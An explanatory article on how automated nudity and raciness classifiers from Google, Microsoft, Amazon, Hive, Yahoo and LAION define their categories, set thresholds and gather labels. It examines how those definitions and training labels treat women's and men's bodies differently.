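# How automated nudity and raciness classifiers define their categories, and how those categories skew

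## How a picture gets a nudity score, and what it means for the score to be skewed

The Guardian's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023) reported that Google's image-analysis service gave the highest possible raciness score to a US National Cancer Institute photograph demonstrating a clinical breast examination. Google and some other companies call a picture "racy" if it is sexually suggestive but not pornographic.

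That score comes from an image classifier built to detect nudity, pornography or suggestiveness. Many of these classifiers call their positive category NSFW, short for "not safe for work", an internet label for pictures that people would rather not open in public. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell such classifiers to any business for a small fee, and others are free to download. Social networks appear to run them, or something close to them, on what their users post. Researchers use them to filter pictures collected from the web before training other models. Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI released in 2022, comes with one that blacks out any generated picture it flags.

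### From picture to verdict

A computer stores a colour picture as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. Most classifiers first shrink the grid. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) tested three NSFW classifiers, two of them on pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers each. A neural network (a long chain of simple arithmetic whose settings come from training) then turns those numbers into a single score or one score per category.

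The score usually runs from 0 to 1 and generally reflects how confident the model is that a picture fits a category, rather than how much nudity the picture shows. The *Visual Moderation* guide from the moderation company Hive describes its scores as the model's certainty that a picture meets the company's definition of a category. A sharp, well-lit topless photograph can therefore score higher than a murky picture of intercourse. Google does not give its customers the number. *Filtering inappropriate content with the Cloud Vision API* (Robinson, 2016) explains that the service computes a score from 0 to 1 for each category and then converts it into one of five likelihoods, from VERY_UNLIKELY to VERY_LIKELY. So the top mark for the breast-examination photograph meant "very likely racy", not "extremely racy".

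A threshold turns the score into a flag. Leu and colleagues write the rule as

$$y(I) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } C(I) > t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $C(I)$ is the score of picture $I$, $t$ is the threshold, and $y = 1$ means that the classifier flags the picture. Somebody has to choose $t$, and often it is the customer. Mahadeokar, Farfade and colleagues (2016), in *open nsfw*, the guide to a free classifier from Yahoo, treat scores below 0.2 as probably safe and scores above 0.8 as very probably NSFW. For everything between, they advise developers to assemble test pictures that fit their own idea of "safe" and to pick a threshold from the results. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, returns every label in which its Rekognition service has at least 50 percent confidence, unless the customer sets another minimum. Cloudinary, a media-hosting company that offers Rekognition to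 its own customers, lets them set a threshold for each category separately; its worked example has 0.85 for female swimwear or underwear and 0.7 for explicit nudity.

A flag does nothing until a person or another program acts on it. An Amazon spokesperson told the Guardian that Rekognition returns labels for human moderators to evaluate and does not decide what is appropriate. But a developer can have software automatically delete flagged posts or show them to fewer people, and in the second case the person who posted may never find out.

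### Three ways to build the category

The most direct method is to gather pictures, have people sort them into two piles, and train a network on the piles. Yahoo's classifier, open_nsfw, works this way. Mahadeokar and colleagues started from a network that could already recognise a thousand everyday categories, and trained it further on pictures labelled NSFW or "suitable for work". Training adjusts the network's settings until pictures from the NSFW pile score near 1 and the others near 0. Nobody writes a rule about skin or nipples, so the category is defined by whatever differences separate the piles, including accidental ones. If one pile held many more women than the other, anything that marks a person as a woman would help the network to sort.

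The other two methods rest on CLIP, an OpenAI model. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pictures from the internet and the text that accompanied them. One half of CLIP converts a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other half converts a phrase into an embedding of the same length. In each round of training, the two halves processed 32,768 pictures and their texts. The training procedure then adjusted both halves so that the embeddings of true pairs pointed in similar directions and those of the billion or so wrong pairings pointed in different directions. As a result, the embedding of a dog photograph is close to that of the words "a photo of a dog", although nobody labelled any dogs. A picture's embedding therefore depends on what people on the web write beside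 similar pictures.

The measure of "similar direction" is cosine similarity. For two embeddings $u$ and $v$,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\| \, \|v\|}$$

To compute the similarity of two embeddings, you multiply their matching numbers, add up the products, and divide by the product of their lengths. The result is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For example, if embeddings had two numbers instead of several hundred, a photograph of a swimmer might have the embedding (3, 4), whose length is 5. If the phrase "a swimming pool" were (4, 3), also of length 5, its similarity to the photograph would be (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96. If "nudity" were (0, 2), of length 2, its similarity would be 8 / 10 = 0.8, and if "a tax form" were (4, −3), its similarity would be (12 − 12) / 25 = 0.

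CLIP usually classifies a picture by comparing it with one phrase per category and choosing the most similar phrase, as *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) describes. This rule puts the picture of the swimmer in the swimming pool category.

Stable Diffusion's safety checker follows a different rule. Its makers had not documented the rule, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked it out from the program's code in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*. (CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* names CLIP as the parent model but has "More information needed" in many of the other fields.) The program computes the embedding of a newly generated picture and compares it with 17 stored embeddings, each made from a phrase and each with its own threshold. If the picture's similarity to any of them exceeds the threshold, the program blacks the picture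 out. Because the program doesn't also compare the picture with harmless phrases, a threshold of 0.75 for "nudity" would black out the swimmer above, even though "a swimming pool" describes the photograph better. This method requires someone to choose the phrases and thresholds, but it needs no labelled pictures.

LAION's filter sits between the two. LAION is a non-profit that publishes huge collections of links to web pictures with their captions, and Schuhmann (2022), in *CLIP based NSFW Detector*, released a small classifier to go with them. The classifier takes the 768 numbers of a picture's CLIP embedding, not its pixels, and returns a value between 0 and 1, with 1 for NSFW. Like Yahoo's network, it learned from labelled examples, but it can use only the distinctions that CLIP preserved in the embedding. Anyone who already has the embeddings can get the NSFW scores with very little extra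 computation. Leu and colleagues flagged pictures above 0.7 when they tested this filter, whereas NVIDIA's *NSFW Filter*, a guide to the copy in the company's data-preparation toolkit, gives a default of 0.5. A photograph that scores 0.6 would therefore not be flagged in their test, but the toolkit would remove it by default.

What open_nsfw counts as sexual depends on its labels. For LAION's filter, it depends on the labels and CLIP's web captions, and for the safety checker, on the phrases, the cut-offs and the same captions. The commercial services publish definitions of what their classifiers are supposed to detect, but a classifier may not have learned to detect exactly that.

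The main systems, by date:

- April 2016: Google makes its Cloud Vision API, which includes SafeSearch detection, generally available. Robinson's description from that August has no "racy" category; Google Cloud's *Detect explicit content (SafeSearch)* now lists one.
- September 2016: Yahoo releases open_nsfw, on which The Register (2016) reported on the 30th. Yahoo's own project has since ended, and *Open-NSFW 2* carries the model on in newer software.
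- August 2019: Amazon updates the nudity and "suggestive" categories of Rekognition.
- 2021: OpenAI publishes CLIP.
- 2022: LAION's filter and the Stable Diffusion safety checker appear.
- February 2024: AWS (2024) launches a new Rekognition model for images, with 26 more labels.
- 2026: NVIDIA still offers LAION's filter in its toolkit.

### Wrong flags and missed pictures

A classifier makes a false positive when it flags a harmless picture and a false negative when it misses a forbidden one. The false positive rate is the share of all harmless pictures that it flags, and the false negative rate is the share of all forbidden pictures that it misses.

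Moving the threshold trades one failure for the other. Take an invented batch of 1,000 pictures, of which 100 are pornographic and 900 harmless:

| Threshold | Pornographic pictures flagged (of 100) | Harmless pictures flagged (of 900) | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 70 | 9 | 30% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 45 | 10% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 98 | 180 | 2% | 20% |

At the lowest threshold almost no pornography gets through, but 180 of the 278 flags are wrong. The 20 percent false positive rate makes this slightly less obvious, because harmless pictures far outnumber the others. Google's customers face the same choice. Robinson advises those who want to avoid false positives to remove only pictures marked VERY_LIKELY, and those who would rather be on the safe side to flag and review everything from POSSIBLE upwards.

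Lowering the false positive and false negative rates at the same time requires a better classifier. AWS (2019) claimed such an improvement for Rekognition's "Explicit Nudity" and "Suggestive" categories, with a false positive rate 68 percent lower and a false negative rate 36 percent lower on average. These are the company's own figures, and an average can improve even if one group of people benefits little.

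Computing the false positive rate separately for each group shows whose harmless pictures are wrongly flagged more often. Suppose that half of the 900 harmless pictures show women and half show men, and that at a threshold of 0.5, 36 of the 45 wrong flags fall on pictures of women and 9 on pictures of men. The false positive rates are then 8 percent for women and 2 percent for men, although the overall rate is 5 percent. If the threshold is raised to 0.8 and the 9 remaining wrong flags fall on 8 pictures of women and 1 of a man, the gap shrinks from 6 percentage points to about 1.6, but the ratio doubles from 4:1 to 8:1. Both measures are correct, so an audit's choice of measure and threshold affects how skewed the classifier appears.

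Leu and colleagues measured false positives by running the classifiers on collections of pictures that they took to be free of NSFW material and counting every flag as an error. They did not measure false negatives, partly because they lacked reliable test sets and partly because they had ethical objections to downloading and keeping NSFW pictures. This decision is reasonable, but it means that a classifier that flagged nothing would get a perfect result on their test. As they acknowledge, a low false positive rate doesn't make a classifier good if it misses most of what it should catch.

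### A gap in the definition and a gap in the errors

People who call a nudity classifier skewed against women may mean one of two things, and evidence for one does not establish the other.

The gap may come from how the category is defined. AWS's *Testing Content Moderation version 7 and transforming the API response* lists Rekognition's current labels, with "Exposed Female Nipple" in the top-level category Explicit and "Exposed Male Nipple" in a milder one, under the heading Non-Explicit Nudity. A program that applied these labels perfectly would still treat a topless woman and a topless man differently. This difference is visible in the label list itself, and better training data would not remove it, because the program's makers chose it as a policy.

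The gap may instead lie in the classifier's mistakes, if it wrongly flags harmless pictures of one group more often than harmless pictures of another. On one collection of web photographs, Leu and colleagues found that LAION's filter wrongly flagged 18.5 percent of the pictures of women and 0.7 percent of the pictures of men. Most of the women in the misclassified pictures from their tests were doing things like playing sports, eating or posing for a camera, which is hard to square with any written definition of nudity. Only a test can reveal this kind of gap, and people can object to it without taking a position on whether nipples count as nudity, because the classifier fails by its own standard.

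The line between the two is less firm than this suggests. Counting errors requires correct labels to compare against, and Leu and colleagues concede that what makes a picture NSFW is ambiguous and varies with culture and context. Even for the breast-examination photograph, whether a high score is an error depends on the category. Robinson wrote that Google trains its "adult" classifier not to flag nudity in a medical context, so an "adult" flag would be an error by that standard. But Google Cloud defines racy content as possibly including "close-ups of sensitive body areas", with no exception for medicine, so the high raciness score is arguably correct under that definition.

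The first kind of gap may also contribute to the second. If the people who label training pictures mark bare female chests as NSFW and bare male chests as fine, training can reward the network for using whatever else distinguishes women from men in those pictures, and the network may then apply those cues to fully dressed women. This mechanism is plausible, but neither Amazon's list of labels nor a table of error rates is enough to show that it operates in any particular classifier.

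## What the written definitions of commercial services and body-part detectors count as sexual

A commercial service's documentation is the main public evidence of what its makers wanted the classifier to detect. It is much weaker evidence of what the network learned, because whoever labelled the training pictures may have read the definition loosely or worked from a different one. Microsoft more or less concedes this in *Learn image moderation concepts*, a guide to one of its older services, which attributes the scores to "a statistical model rather than manually coded outcomes" and recommends that customers test the service on their own pictures.

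### "Adult" and "racy"

Google rates each picture separately for adult, racy, medical, violent and "spoof" content (mostly memes). According to Google Cloud's *Class SafeSearchAnnotation (3.0.0)*, adult content may contain nudity, pornographic images or cartoons, or sexual activities, while racy content may include "skimpy or sheer clothing", "strategically covered nudity", "lewd or provocative poses" and close-ups of "sensitive body areas". Each category gets one of five likelihoods. In Google Cloud's sample response, a picture is rated UNLIKELY for adult and POSSIBLE for racy.

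Neither definition mentions men or women, but both are loose. Google's list of racy features begins with "may include (but is not limited to)", so a picture with none of the four features could still be racy, and it is hard to prove from the wording alone that a flag is wrong. Google also doesn't specify how little clothing is skimpy or which areas of the body are sensitive. If the people who label pictures consider a woman's chest sensitive but not a man's, the category will treat men and women differently, with no mention of this in the documentation.

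Google was more specific in 2016. Robinson asked an engineer on the SafeSearch models what they look for, and wrote that Google trained the adult classifier to separate pornographic from non-pornographic pictures. He wrote that the classifier exempted nudity in medical, scientific, educational and artistic contexts, though tests on medical photographs have since put this in doubt. Swimsuit and lingerie photographs were supposed to pass because clothing covers the "strategic" parts. The current definition of adult content lists plain "nudity" and has no such exemption. Reference pages are short, so the omission doesn't prove that Google changed the training, but customers no longer have a stated exemption to cite. The examples of racy content now include "strategically covered nudity", so a picture kept out of the adult category in 2016 because of its covering can now be classified as racy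 for the same reason.

Ignoring racy flags on pictures that also get a high medical rating probably wouldn't restore the medical exemption, because the medical classifier works more like a gore warning than a test of medical purpose. According to Robinson, it looks for graphic photographs of open wounds, genital close-ups and severe symptoms of disease, and it returned UNLIKELY for a picture that clearly showed a medical procedure, because nothing in the picture was shocking.

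Microsoft has also used the categories "adult" and "racy". For its Azure Vision service, it defines adult images as explicitly sexual, often with nudity and sexual acts, and racy images as sexually suggestive and often less explicit than adult ones. The service returns a score between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no result for each category. The definition of "racy" adds little to the dictionary meaning and names no garment, pose or body part. The wording for an older service, Azure Content Moderator, was even vaguer. It described a racy picture as one that people might consider suggestive or mature "in certain situations", without specifying the situations.

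### From certainty to severity

Microsoft deprecated Content Moderator in February 2024 and will retire it on 15 March 2027. Its replacement, Azure AI Content Safety, has a single "sexual" category with several severity levels, whereas the old service made a binary decision for each type of content, according to Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*. For images, the levels are 0 (safe), 2 (low), 4 (medium) and 6 (high).

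In documentation last updated on 21 November 2025, Microsoft describes the new service's level as a measure of how severe the consequences of showing the content would be. A level 2 rating therefore means that the model classed the picture as mild, not that it was unsure whether the picture was pornographic. Customers now choose how much sexual content they will tolerate, whereas the old service had them choose how certain the classifier had to be before it flagged a picture.

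Microsoft gives the fullest account of the levels in its guide to the content filters of Foundry, its platform for building AI applications:

- Safe: non-sexual nudity, clothing, sexual wellness, hugging, and kissing without tongue.
- Low: fashion modelling, body art, nudity in artwork and "racy display".
- Medium: sexual modelling, pole dancing, "soft nudity in artwork", and erotic or pornographic scenes without visible penetration.
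- High: explicit depictions of sexual organs and acts, including sex in artwork, in the same list as rape and the sexual abuse of children.

Unlike Google's current wording, this scheme has an explicit place for nudity that isn't sexual. A photograph of a breast examination ought to be safe under it. But the levels are strange in practice. "Soft" nudity in artwork ranks above nudity in artwork, with no explanation of the difference. Taken literally, the scheme ranks a fashion photograph of a model in a winter coat above a non-sexual photograph of a naked person. The only example of a low-severity picture is "Depictions of people". The guide also labels the setting that flags everything from low severity upwards "least restrictive", although that setting blocks the most.

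### Lists of body parts and clothes

Amazon and Hive define their categories mainly by listing what is visible. Amazon's current list for pictures dates from 1 February 2024, when AWS expanded it from two tiers to three. The top tier has broad categories such as Explicit, the second has narrower ones such as Explicit Nudity, and the third names body parts, as in Exposed Buttocks or Anus. AWS returns each label with its tier and the name of the label above it. AWS markets the hierarchy as a way for customers to write different rules for different countries and audiences.

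The revision also removed several words that express a judgement. AWS split "Suggestive", a top-level category in the previous version, 6.1, into "Swimwear or Underwear" and "Non-Explicit Nudity of Intimate parts and Kissing". "Sexual Situations" corresponds to "Kissing on the Lips" in the new list, and "Barechested Male" to "Exposed Male Nipple". The new labels are easier to check, since it is clearer whether two people are kissing than whether their situation is sexual. They are still part of a content-moderation list, so a customer who blocks the whole category that includes kissing will also block images such as a kiss at a wedding.

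Hive goes into far more detail. Its main set of classes sorts pictures into explicit (general_nsfw), suggestive (general_suggestive) and clean. The explicit class includes genitals, buttocks, female nipples, sex acts, sex toys, and full nudity even where a pose hides everything. The suggestive class includes shirtless men, people in only underwear or swimwear, and breasts without visible nipples. Hive also decides many small cases that the other companies leave open. Kissing is clean unless a tongue is visible, which makes it suggestive. Leggings, unclothed mannequins and unclothed toddlers are clean, and so is a frame from a pornographic film if it contains no nudity or sexual content.

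Clarifai, another seller of image classifiers, offers *nsfw-clustering*, which groups similar pictures that are unsafe to view in "American workplaces". It has two categories, NSFW and SFW ("safe for work"). Clarifai built it with about 8 million in-house pictures, of which it set aside 400,000 for validation, and last updated it on 25 October 2024. The company's description mentions "suggestive or sexually explicit nudity" but no body part, garment or pose. The description makes clear which country's norms apply, but those norms vary between workplaces. A picture of a mastectomy scar, for example, is ordinary in a hospital but not in a bank.

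| Service | What the wording names | Labels specific to one sex | Clothing | Pose or act | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud SafeSearch | Nudity, pornography, "sensitive body areas" | None | Skimpy or sheer | Sexual activities; lewd or provocative poses | No exemptions in the current definitions |
| Microsoft Azure Vision | Nudity, explicitness, suggestiveness | None | Not mentioned | Sexual acts | Not mentioned |
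| Microsoft severity levels | Types of scene, from hugging to rape | None | "Clothing" is safe, fashion modelling is low | Kissing, pole dancing, sexual acts | Non-sexual nudity is safe; art ranges from low to high |
| AWS Rekognition, version 7 | Nipples, buttocks, anus, genitalia | Nipples, genitalia, swimwear and underwear | Swimwear and underwear | Kissing, sexual activity | Separate markers for animated and illustrated content |
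| Hive | Body parts, garments, objects and acts | Nipples, nudity, bare chests, cleavage, underwear, swimwear | Many specific garments | Sexual positions, touching, implied sex | One set of classes exempts art and diagrams |
| Clarifai | Suggestive or explicit nudity | None | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | An American workplace |

### Where a person's sex changes the category

Under Hive's definitions, a woman's bare nipples make a photograph explicit, while a man's bare chest makes it suggestive. As with Amazon's labels, the difference is part of the definitions themselves, so a website that removes only explicit pictures will delete a beach photograph of a topless woman and keep a similar one of a topless man.

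A definition can count women's nipples as nudity and leave out men's without saying so. Amazon's version 6.1 had a label called "Nudity", next to others for graphic male and graphic female nudity. AWS's table for converting old labels into new ones replaces "Nudity" with "Exposed Female Nipple" and "Exposed Buttocks or Anus". The bare male chest had its own label in the milder Suggestive category. So "Nudity" covered women's nipples but not men's, which a customer reading only the old list could easily have missed. Google and Microsoft also use the plain word "nudity" in their definitions, and the Amazon case shows that this neutral wording is poor evidence that the category is neutral.

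Hive's smaller rules also differ by sex. Of the 26 sets of classes it defines, eight concern only women's bodies or clothing, such as bras, cleavage and female swimwear, and four concern only men's. Hive counts visible pubic hair as female nudity even when the genitals are out of view, but its definition of male nudity has no such rule. The class for female swimwear excludes men "even if wearing revealing or feminine swimwear", and Hive has no class for male swimwear.

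Some of these differences make the definitions stricter for men. Hive's class for shirtless men includes a man in a crop top that shows his belly button, and its general suggestive class includes everything in the shirtless class. Neither class lists a woman's bare midriff. For websites that allow swimwear, Hive suggests flagging pictures that score above 0.9 for suggestive content unless they also score above 0.9 for female swimwear. If the classifier followed the definitions exactly, this rule would allow a woman in a bikini but flag a man in swimming trunks, because he is shirtless and no swimwear class covers him. The customer could fix this by adding an exception for shirtless men.

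### What a labeller can see and what a labeller must judge

Two people looking at a sharp photograph will usually agree on whether it shows a nipple, but they may well disagree on whether a pose is lewd, a dress skimpy or a look provocative, even when both apply the definition in good faith. An auditor can therefore show that a flag for "Exposed Female Nipple" is wrong if a shirt covers the nipple, but people can still dispute whether a flag for "racy" is wrong.

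To label a nipple as female, somebody must also judge the person's sex, perhaps from the face, hair or shape of the body. A classifier that follows a sex-specific definition has to make the same distinction. Hive's definition of male nudity also applies to transgender people, and its breast class includes photographs of a person with both breasts and male genitals. These rules settle some difficult cases, but they don't specify how to label a flat, bare chest when the person's sex isn't obvious.

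Some of Hive's rules depend on facts outside the picture. A suggestive pose doesn't count as "sexual intent" if the original picture, before cropping or blurring, contained no nudity. Bare arms, legs and chests don't count if the picture is non-pornographic "in origin/nature". Two nearly identical close-ups of a face could therefore need different labels because one came from a pornographic film. The network has access only to the pixels. It can learn to predict the origin from lighting, expression or the kind of person in the frame, but those predictions may be wrong most often for people who resemble those in the pornographic pictures. We can't determine whether this happens from the definition alone.

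Companies handle context unevenly. Hive's main explicit class includes textbook illustrations of genitalia. Customers who want to allow these illustrations can use the "realistic" set instead, which exempts classical paintings, sculptures and medical diagrams. That set lists no exemption for medical photographs, so a breast-examination photograph with a visible nipple counts as explicit under either definition.

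*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a test for image filters that have to adapt to different policies, lists exposed genitalia, anuses and "female nipples/areolae" as triggers and handles context separately, through exemptions. It exempts medical or educational material, which has its own yes-or-no question, and nudity that results from a cultural custom or a sport such as sumo. A filter can therefore correctly detect a nipple and still let the picture through, and an auditor can more easily trace a mistake to the filter's judgement of the body or of the context. The nipple rule is still sex-specific, and some triggers still require judgement, such as "sexually suggestive" actions, for which licking one's lips is given as an example.

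### Counting body parts with NudeNet

NudeNet is a free program that locates and labels body parts, and its labels don't seem to include words like "racy". Researchers often use it to check whether they have stopped an image generator from producing nudity, but they still have to decide which body parts count as nudity.

*Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) counts nine classes of exposed body parts as nudity if NudeNet's confidence score is at least 0.6: buttocks, anuses, female genitalia, male genitalia, female breasts, male breasts, feet, armpits and bellies. *SHIFT* (2026) uses the same nine and groups them into female, male and common to both. A man's bare chest and a woman's each add one to the count, so the count doesn't follow the female-nipple rule, although the detector still has to assign a sex to every bare chest. Having separate labels for men and women makes the definition treat them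 differently only if someone ranks one label above the other or leaves one out.

The list is also too long. *SHIFT* counts a generated picture as inappropriate if any of the nine classes appears in it, or if a second classifier flags it, so a picture of somebody barefoot on a sofa would qualify. The detailed counts below, from *ScaleErasure* (2026), a comparison of ways to remove nudity from an image generator, show how much this matters. They are numbers of detections on pictures made from I2P, a standard collection of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. "Base model" is the unmodified generator, and UCE is one of the older removal methods in the comparison.

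| Body parts that NudeNet detected | Base model | UCE | ScaleErasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armpits, bellies and feet | 711 | 288 | 135 |
| Female breasts | 283 | 303 | 33 |
| Male breasts | 28 | 13 | 1 |
| Genitalia, anuses and buttocks | 20 | 42 | 13 |
| Total | 1,042 | 646 | 182 |

Armpits, bellies and feet make up 68 percent of the detections counted as nudity in the base model's pictures. UCE lowers the total by 38 percent, but detections of female breasts rise slightly and detections of genitalia, anuses and buttocks double. By Amazon's or Hive's definition of explicit content, UCE made the pictures more explicit. ScaleErasure does reduce the parts that most people would call nudity, with female breasts falling from 283 to 33, but readers couldn't tell that from its total alone.

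NudeNet detected 283 female and 28 male breasts in the base model's images, but the counts alone don't show how much of this tenfold difference is due to the detector. The generator may have drawn many more topless women than topless men, or NudeNet may be better at finding female breasts, or it may label some men's chests as female. To tell these apart, somebody would have to look at the pictures and count.

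### Grades from another program

*Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) measures generated pictures in two ways that sit at opposite ends of this range. One is the share of a visible person that consists of bare skin:

$$\text{skin}(x) = \frac{A_{\text{body}}}{A_{\text{body}} + A_{\text{face}} + A_{\text{clothes}} + A_{\text{hair}}}$$

Each $A$ is an area in pixels, and $A_{\text{body}}$ covers bare skin other than the face. If a person in picture $x$ takes up 50,000 pixels, of which 20,000 are bare body skin, the result is 0.4. The face counts only in the denominator, because otherwise an ordinary portrait would score high. Anyone can check this number against the picture, but it measures exposed skin rather than sexual content, so a swimmer scores higher than a fully dressed couple in a sexual position.

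The other measure is a classifier from the stock-picture company Freepik that grades each picture as neutral, low, medium or high. Freepik adapted a general image model to this task with 100,000 "synthetically labeled" pictures, which normally means that a program, not a person, assigned the labels. *Bias at the End of the Score* describes the classifier as the most accurate public NSFW detector, especially on generated pictures.

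Accuracy here means agreement with a set of labels. If the labelling program tended to grade a woman in a swimsuit as "medium" and a man in trunks as "low", Freepik's classifier could learn to do the same, and a test against labels from a similar program would count those grades as correct. The names of the four grades would not reveal the difference, so one would have to examine the labels to find it.

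## What the training labels of open_nsfw and LAION's filter record

Nobody outside Yahoo can examine the labels behind open_nsfw, because the company never released the pictures. *open nsfw*, its guide to the model, describes them only as "editorially labelled", which probably means that staff or contractors looked at each picture and sorted it. Yahoo didn't publish how many people did the sorting, what instructions they followed, how often they disagreed or how many of the pictures showed women. It withheld the dataset and "other details" because of the nature of the data. That is a good reason not to hand out a large collection of pornography, but Yahoo could still have published its labelling instructions.

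Yahoo's engineers wrote that defining NSFW material "is subjective" and that a picture can be objectionable in one context and suitable in another. They therefore restricted the model to pornographic pictures and did not try to cover sketches, cartoons, text or violence. But this restriction doesn't define where pornography begins. If the collection included lingerie advertisements or topless sunbathers, someone had to decide whether to label them NSFW. If open_nsfw gives a swimsuit photograph a score of 0.9, the score is wrong by Yahoo's stated scope, but without the labels nobody can tell whether the network misread the picture or correctly learned that the labellers marked such pictures as NSFW.

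The network is a smaller version of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier with 50 layers. Yahoo halved the number of filters (small pattern detectors) in each layer to make the model fast and light. Yahoo acknowledged that a deeper or wider network could be more accurate, and did not guarantee any level of accuracy.

Developers whose idea of NSFW differs from Yahoo's can choose their own threshold or fine-tune the model by continuing its training on pictures they have labelled themselves. Changing the threshold changes how many pictures are flagged, but not how the model ranks them. If the model gives a picture of a woman in a swimsuit 0.6 and a pornographic photograph 0.5, any threshold that flags the pornography also flags the swimsuit. Fine-tuning can reverse the order, but developers then have to collect and label pornography, the work a free classifier was supposed to save them.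 Many users therefore probably keep Yahoo's category.

Yahoo's code last changed in November 2018, but other software still relies on the same labels. Wolfram's *"NSFWImage" (Built-in Classifier)*, a function in the company's programming language, uses Yahoo's model to determine whether a picture is pornographic. Because the network is public, researchers have also generated pictures that it scores highly, which gives some idea of what it learned from the secret labels.

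### Labels that record where somebody posted a picture

In January 2019, alex000kim (2019), in *NSFW Data Scraper*, offered a way to collect training pictures without labelling them one by one. Synced (2019), a news site about AI, identified him as Alexander Kim, a data scientist in Montréal. His scripts work through lists of web sources, one list for each of five "loosely defined" categories, and download whatever pictures they find there:

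- Drawings: harmless drawings, including anime.
- Hentai: pornographic anime and other pornographic drawings.
- Neutral: harmless pictures of everyday things and people.
- Porn: pornographic pictures.
- Sexy: "sexually explicit images, but not pornography. Think nude photos, playboy, bikini, etc."

Most of the sources are subreddits, which are topic forums on Reddit. A picture gets the label "porn" because somebody posted it in a forum on the porn list. Whoever compiled the lists decided what each forum is about, and Reddit users decided which pictures to post there, but nobody has to check whether a particular picture fits the definition.

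Synced presented the removal of people from the process as a benefit, since looking at disturbing pictures all day can contribute to post-traumatic stress disorder. But it also makes the labels less reliable, and alex000kim warns at the top of his guide that the dataset is noisy. Some of the noise may be harmless, because a network trained on tens of thousands of pictures can mostly ignore a few landscapes that end up in the porn folder at random, but a consistent pattern is worse. If people post ordinary photographs of clothed women in sexual forums more often than ordinary photographs of clothed men, the label "sexy" partly reflects what those people found attractive, and a network can learn their taste along with the category. This risk is plausible but unmeasured, because the guide doesn't give the number of women and men in each folder.

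The definition of "sexy" is odd because it groups bikini photographs with nude ones. Few people would call a bikini photograph sexually explicit, and many would call a nude photograph more explicit. The version that Synced quoted in January 2019 also listed beach volleyball, which the later guide omits, though deleting the words would not by itself have deleted any pictures. The definition names neither sex, but *Playboy* and bikinis are both associated with women, and none of the examples is typically male.

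Part of this information got lost as others reused the pictures. The scraper's code appeared online on 11 January 2019, and *NSFW Detection Machine Learning Model* (GantMan, 2019) followed nine days later. It credits the scraper for its training data and also powers NSFW JS, a version for websites. GantMan describes "sexy" as "sexually explicit images, not pornography" and leaves out the examples. A developer who reads only this description would not expect the class to contain swimwear. Another open classifier, rockyzhengwu's *NSFW Model*, has the same five classes and refers readers to the scraper's guide for what the labels mean.

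The accuracy figures for these models sound better than they are. alex000kim reports 91 percent, but his scripts create the test set by moving 2,000 random pictures per class out of the training folders, so the test labels come from the same forums as the training labels. The figure therefore measures how often the network correctly guesses which list a picture came from, and repeating a forum's mistake counts as a correct answer. GantMan, who reports 93 percent, supplies a program that uses the model to help find errors in the training data, presumably by flagging pictures whose labels have a low probability under the model. This could catch an occasional mislabeled landscape, but it is much less likely to catch a mistake so common that the model has learned it.

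Users of a five-class model also have to decide whether "sexy" counts as NSFW. In GantMan's guide, a sample picture scores 0.52 for sexy, 0.44 for porn and less than 0.02 for each of the other classes. Leu and colleagues tested a five-class network trained on the scraper's pictures and flagged a picture only if its porn score exceeded 0.7, so they would not have flagged this one. In *DiffusionDB* (2022), a collection of AI-generated pictures and their prompts, the NSFW score is the sum of the scores for porn, hentai and a class called "sexual". By that rule the sample picture would get 0.98 out of 1.

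### How LAION found its examples

LAION wanted everything connected with its largest dataset to be open-source, so it ruled out commercial classifiers and built its own. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022), the paper on that dataset of 5.85 billion captioned pictures, describes two models. LAION began with an EfficientNet, an image network that works on pixels, to sort pictures into the five classes, then moved to the smaller classifier on CLIP embeddings that it released as its filter.

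To get labelled pictures, they went through these steps:

1. They started from LAION-400M, an earlier collection of about 400 million web pictures with captions.
2. They chose keywords related to each of the five classes.
3. They retrieved the pictures whose CLIP embeddings were close to those of the keywords. A picture's class came from the keyword that found it.
4. They added harmless pictures from WikiArt, a website of artworks, and from Danbooru, a collection of anime drawings, to the "drawing" class. NSFW pictures from Danbooru went into "hentai".

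| Class | Pictures | Share of all pictures | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 369,507 | 54.1% | Harmless |
| Drawing | 39,026 | 5.7% | Harmless |
| Porn | 207,969 | 30.5% | NSFW |
| Sexy | 37,914 | 5.6% | NSFW |
| Hentai | 28,134 | 4.1% | NSFW |

"Sexy" pictures make up about 14 percent of the 274,017 NSFW examples. Schuhmann and colleagues do not define "sexy". The shared class names suggest they meant the same as alex000kim, in which case some of the model's NSFW training examples showed swimwear. Flagging a bikini photograph could then be correct by this standard but an error by Yahoo's, even though both models use the label NSFW.

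The EfficientNet still returns five scores, so users can undo the merger. LAION combined porn, hentai and sexy into one category before training the released filter, so it returns a single number that users cannot separate. Somebody who wants to keep beach photographs and remove pornography can only raise the threshold, which works if the beach photographs score lower.

The keywords are also missing from the paper. *LAION-5B*, the blog post that announced the dataset (Beaumont, 2022), gives some of the searches used to build a similar tool that detects watermarks, such as "cat watermark" and "landscape watermark". The equivalent list for "sexy" would be more revealing, because a search for "sexy woman" produces a different class from a search for "sexy person". Even "sexy" alone will retrieve mostly women if CLIP places the word closer to images of women than to images of men.

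### The circle between CLIP and the labels

CLIP has two jobs in this procedure. It picks the training examples, and it then supplies the only information about them that the filter receives. If $e(I)$ is the embedding of picture $I$, the labels of the retrieved pictures follow roughly this rule:

$$y(I) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } e(I) \text{ is close to a keyword for porn, hentai or sexy} \\ 0 & \text{if } e(I) \text{ is close to a keyword for neutral or drawing} \end{cases}$$

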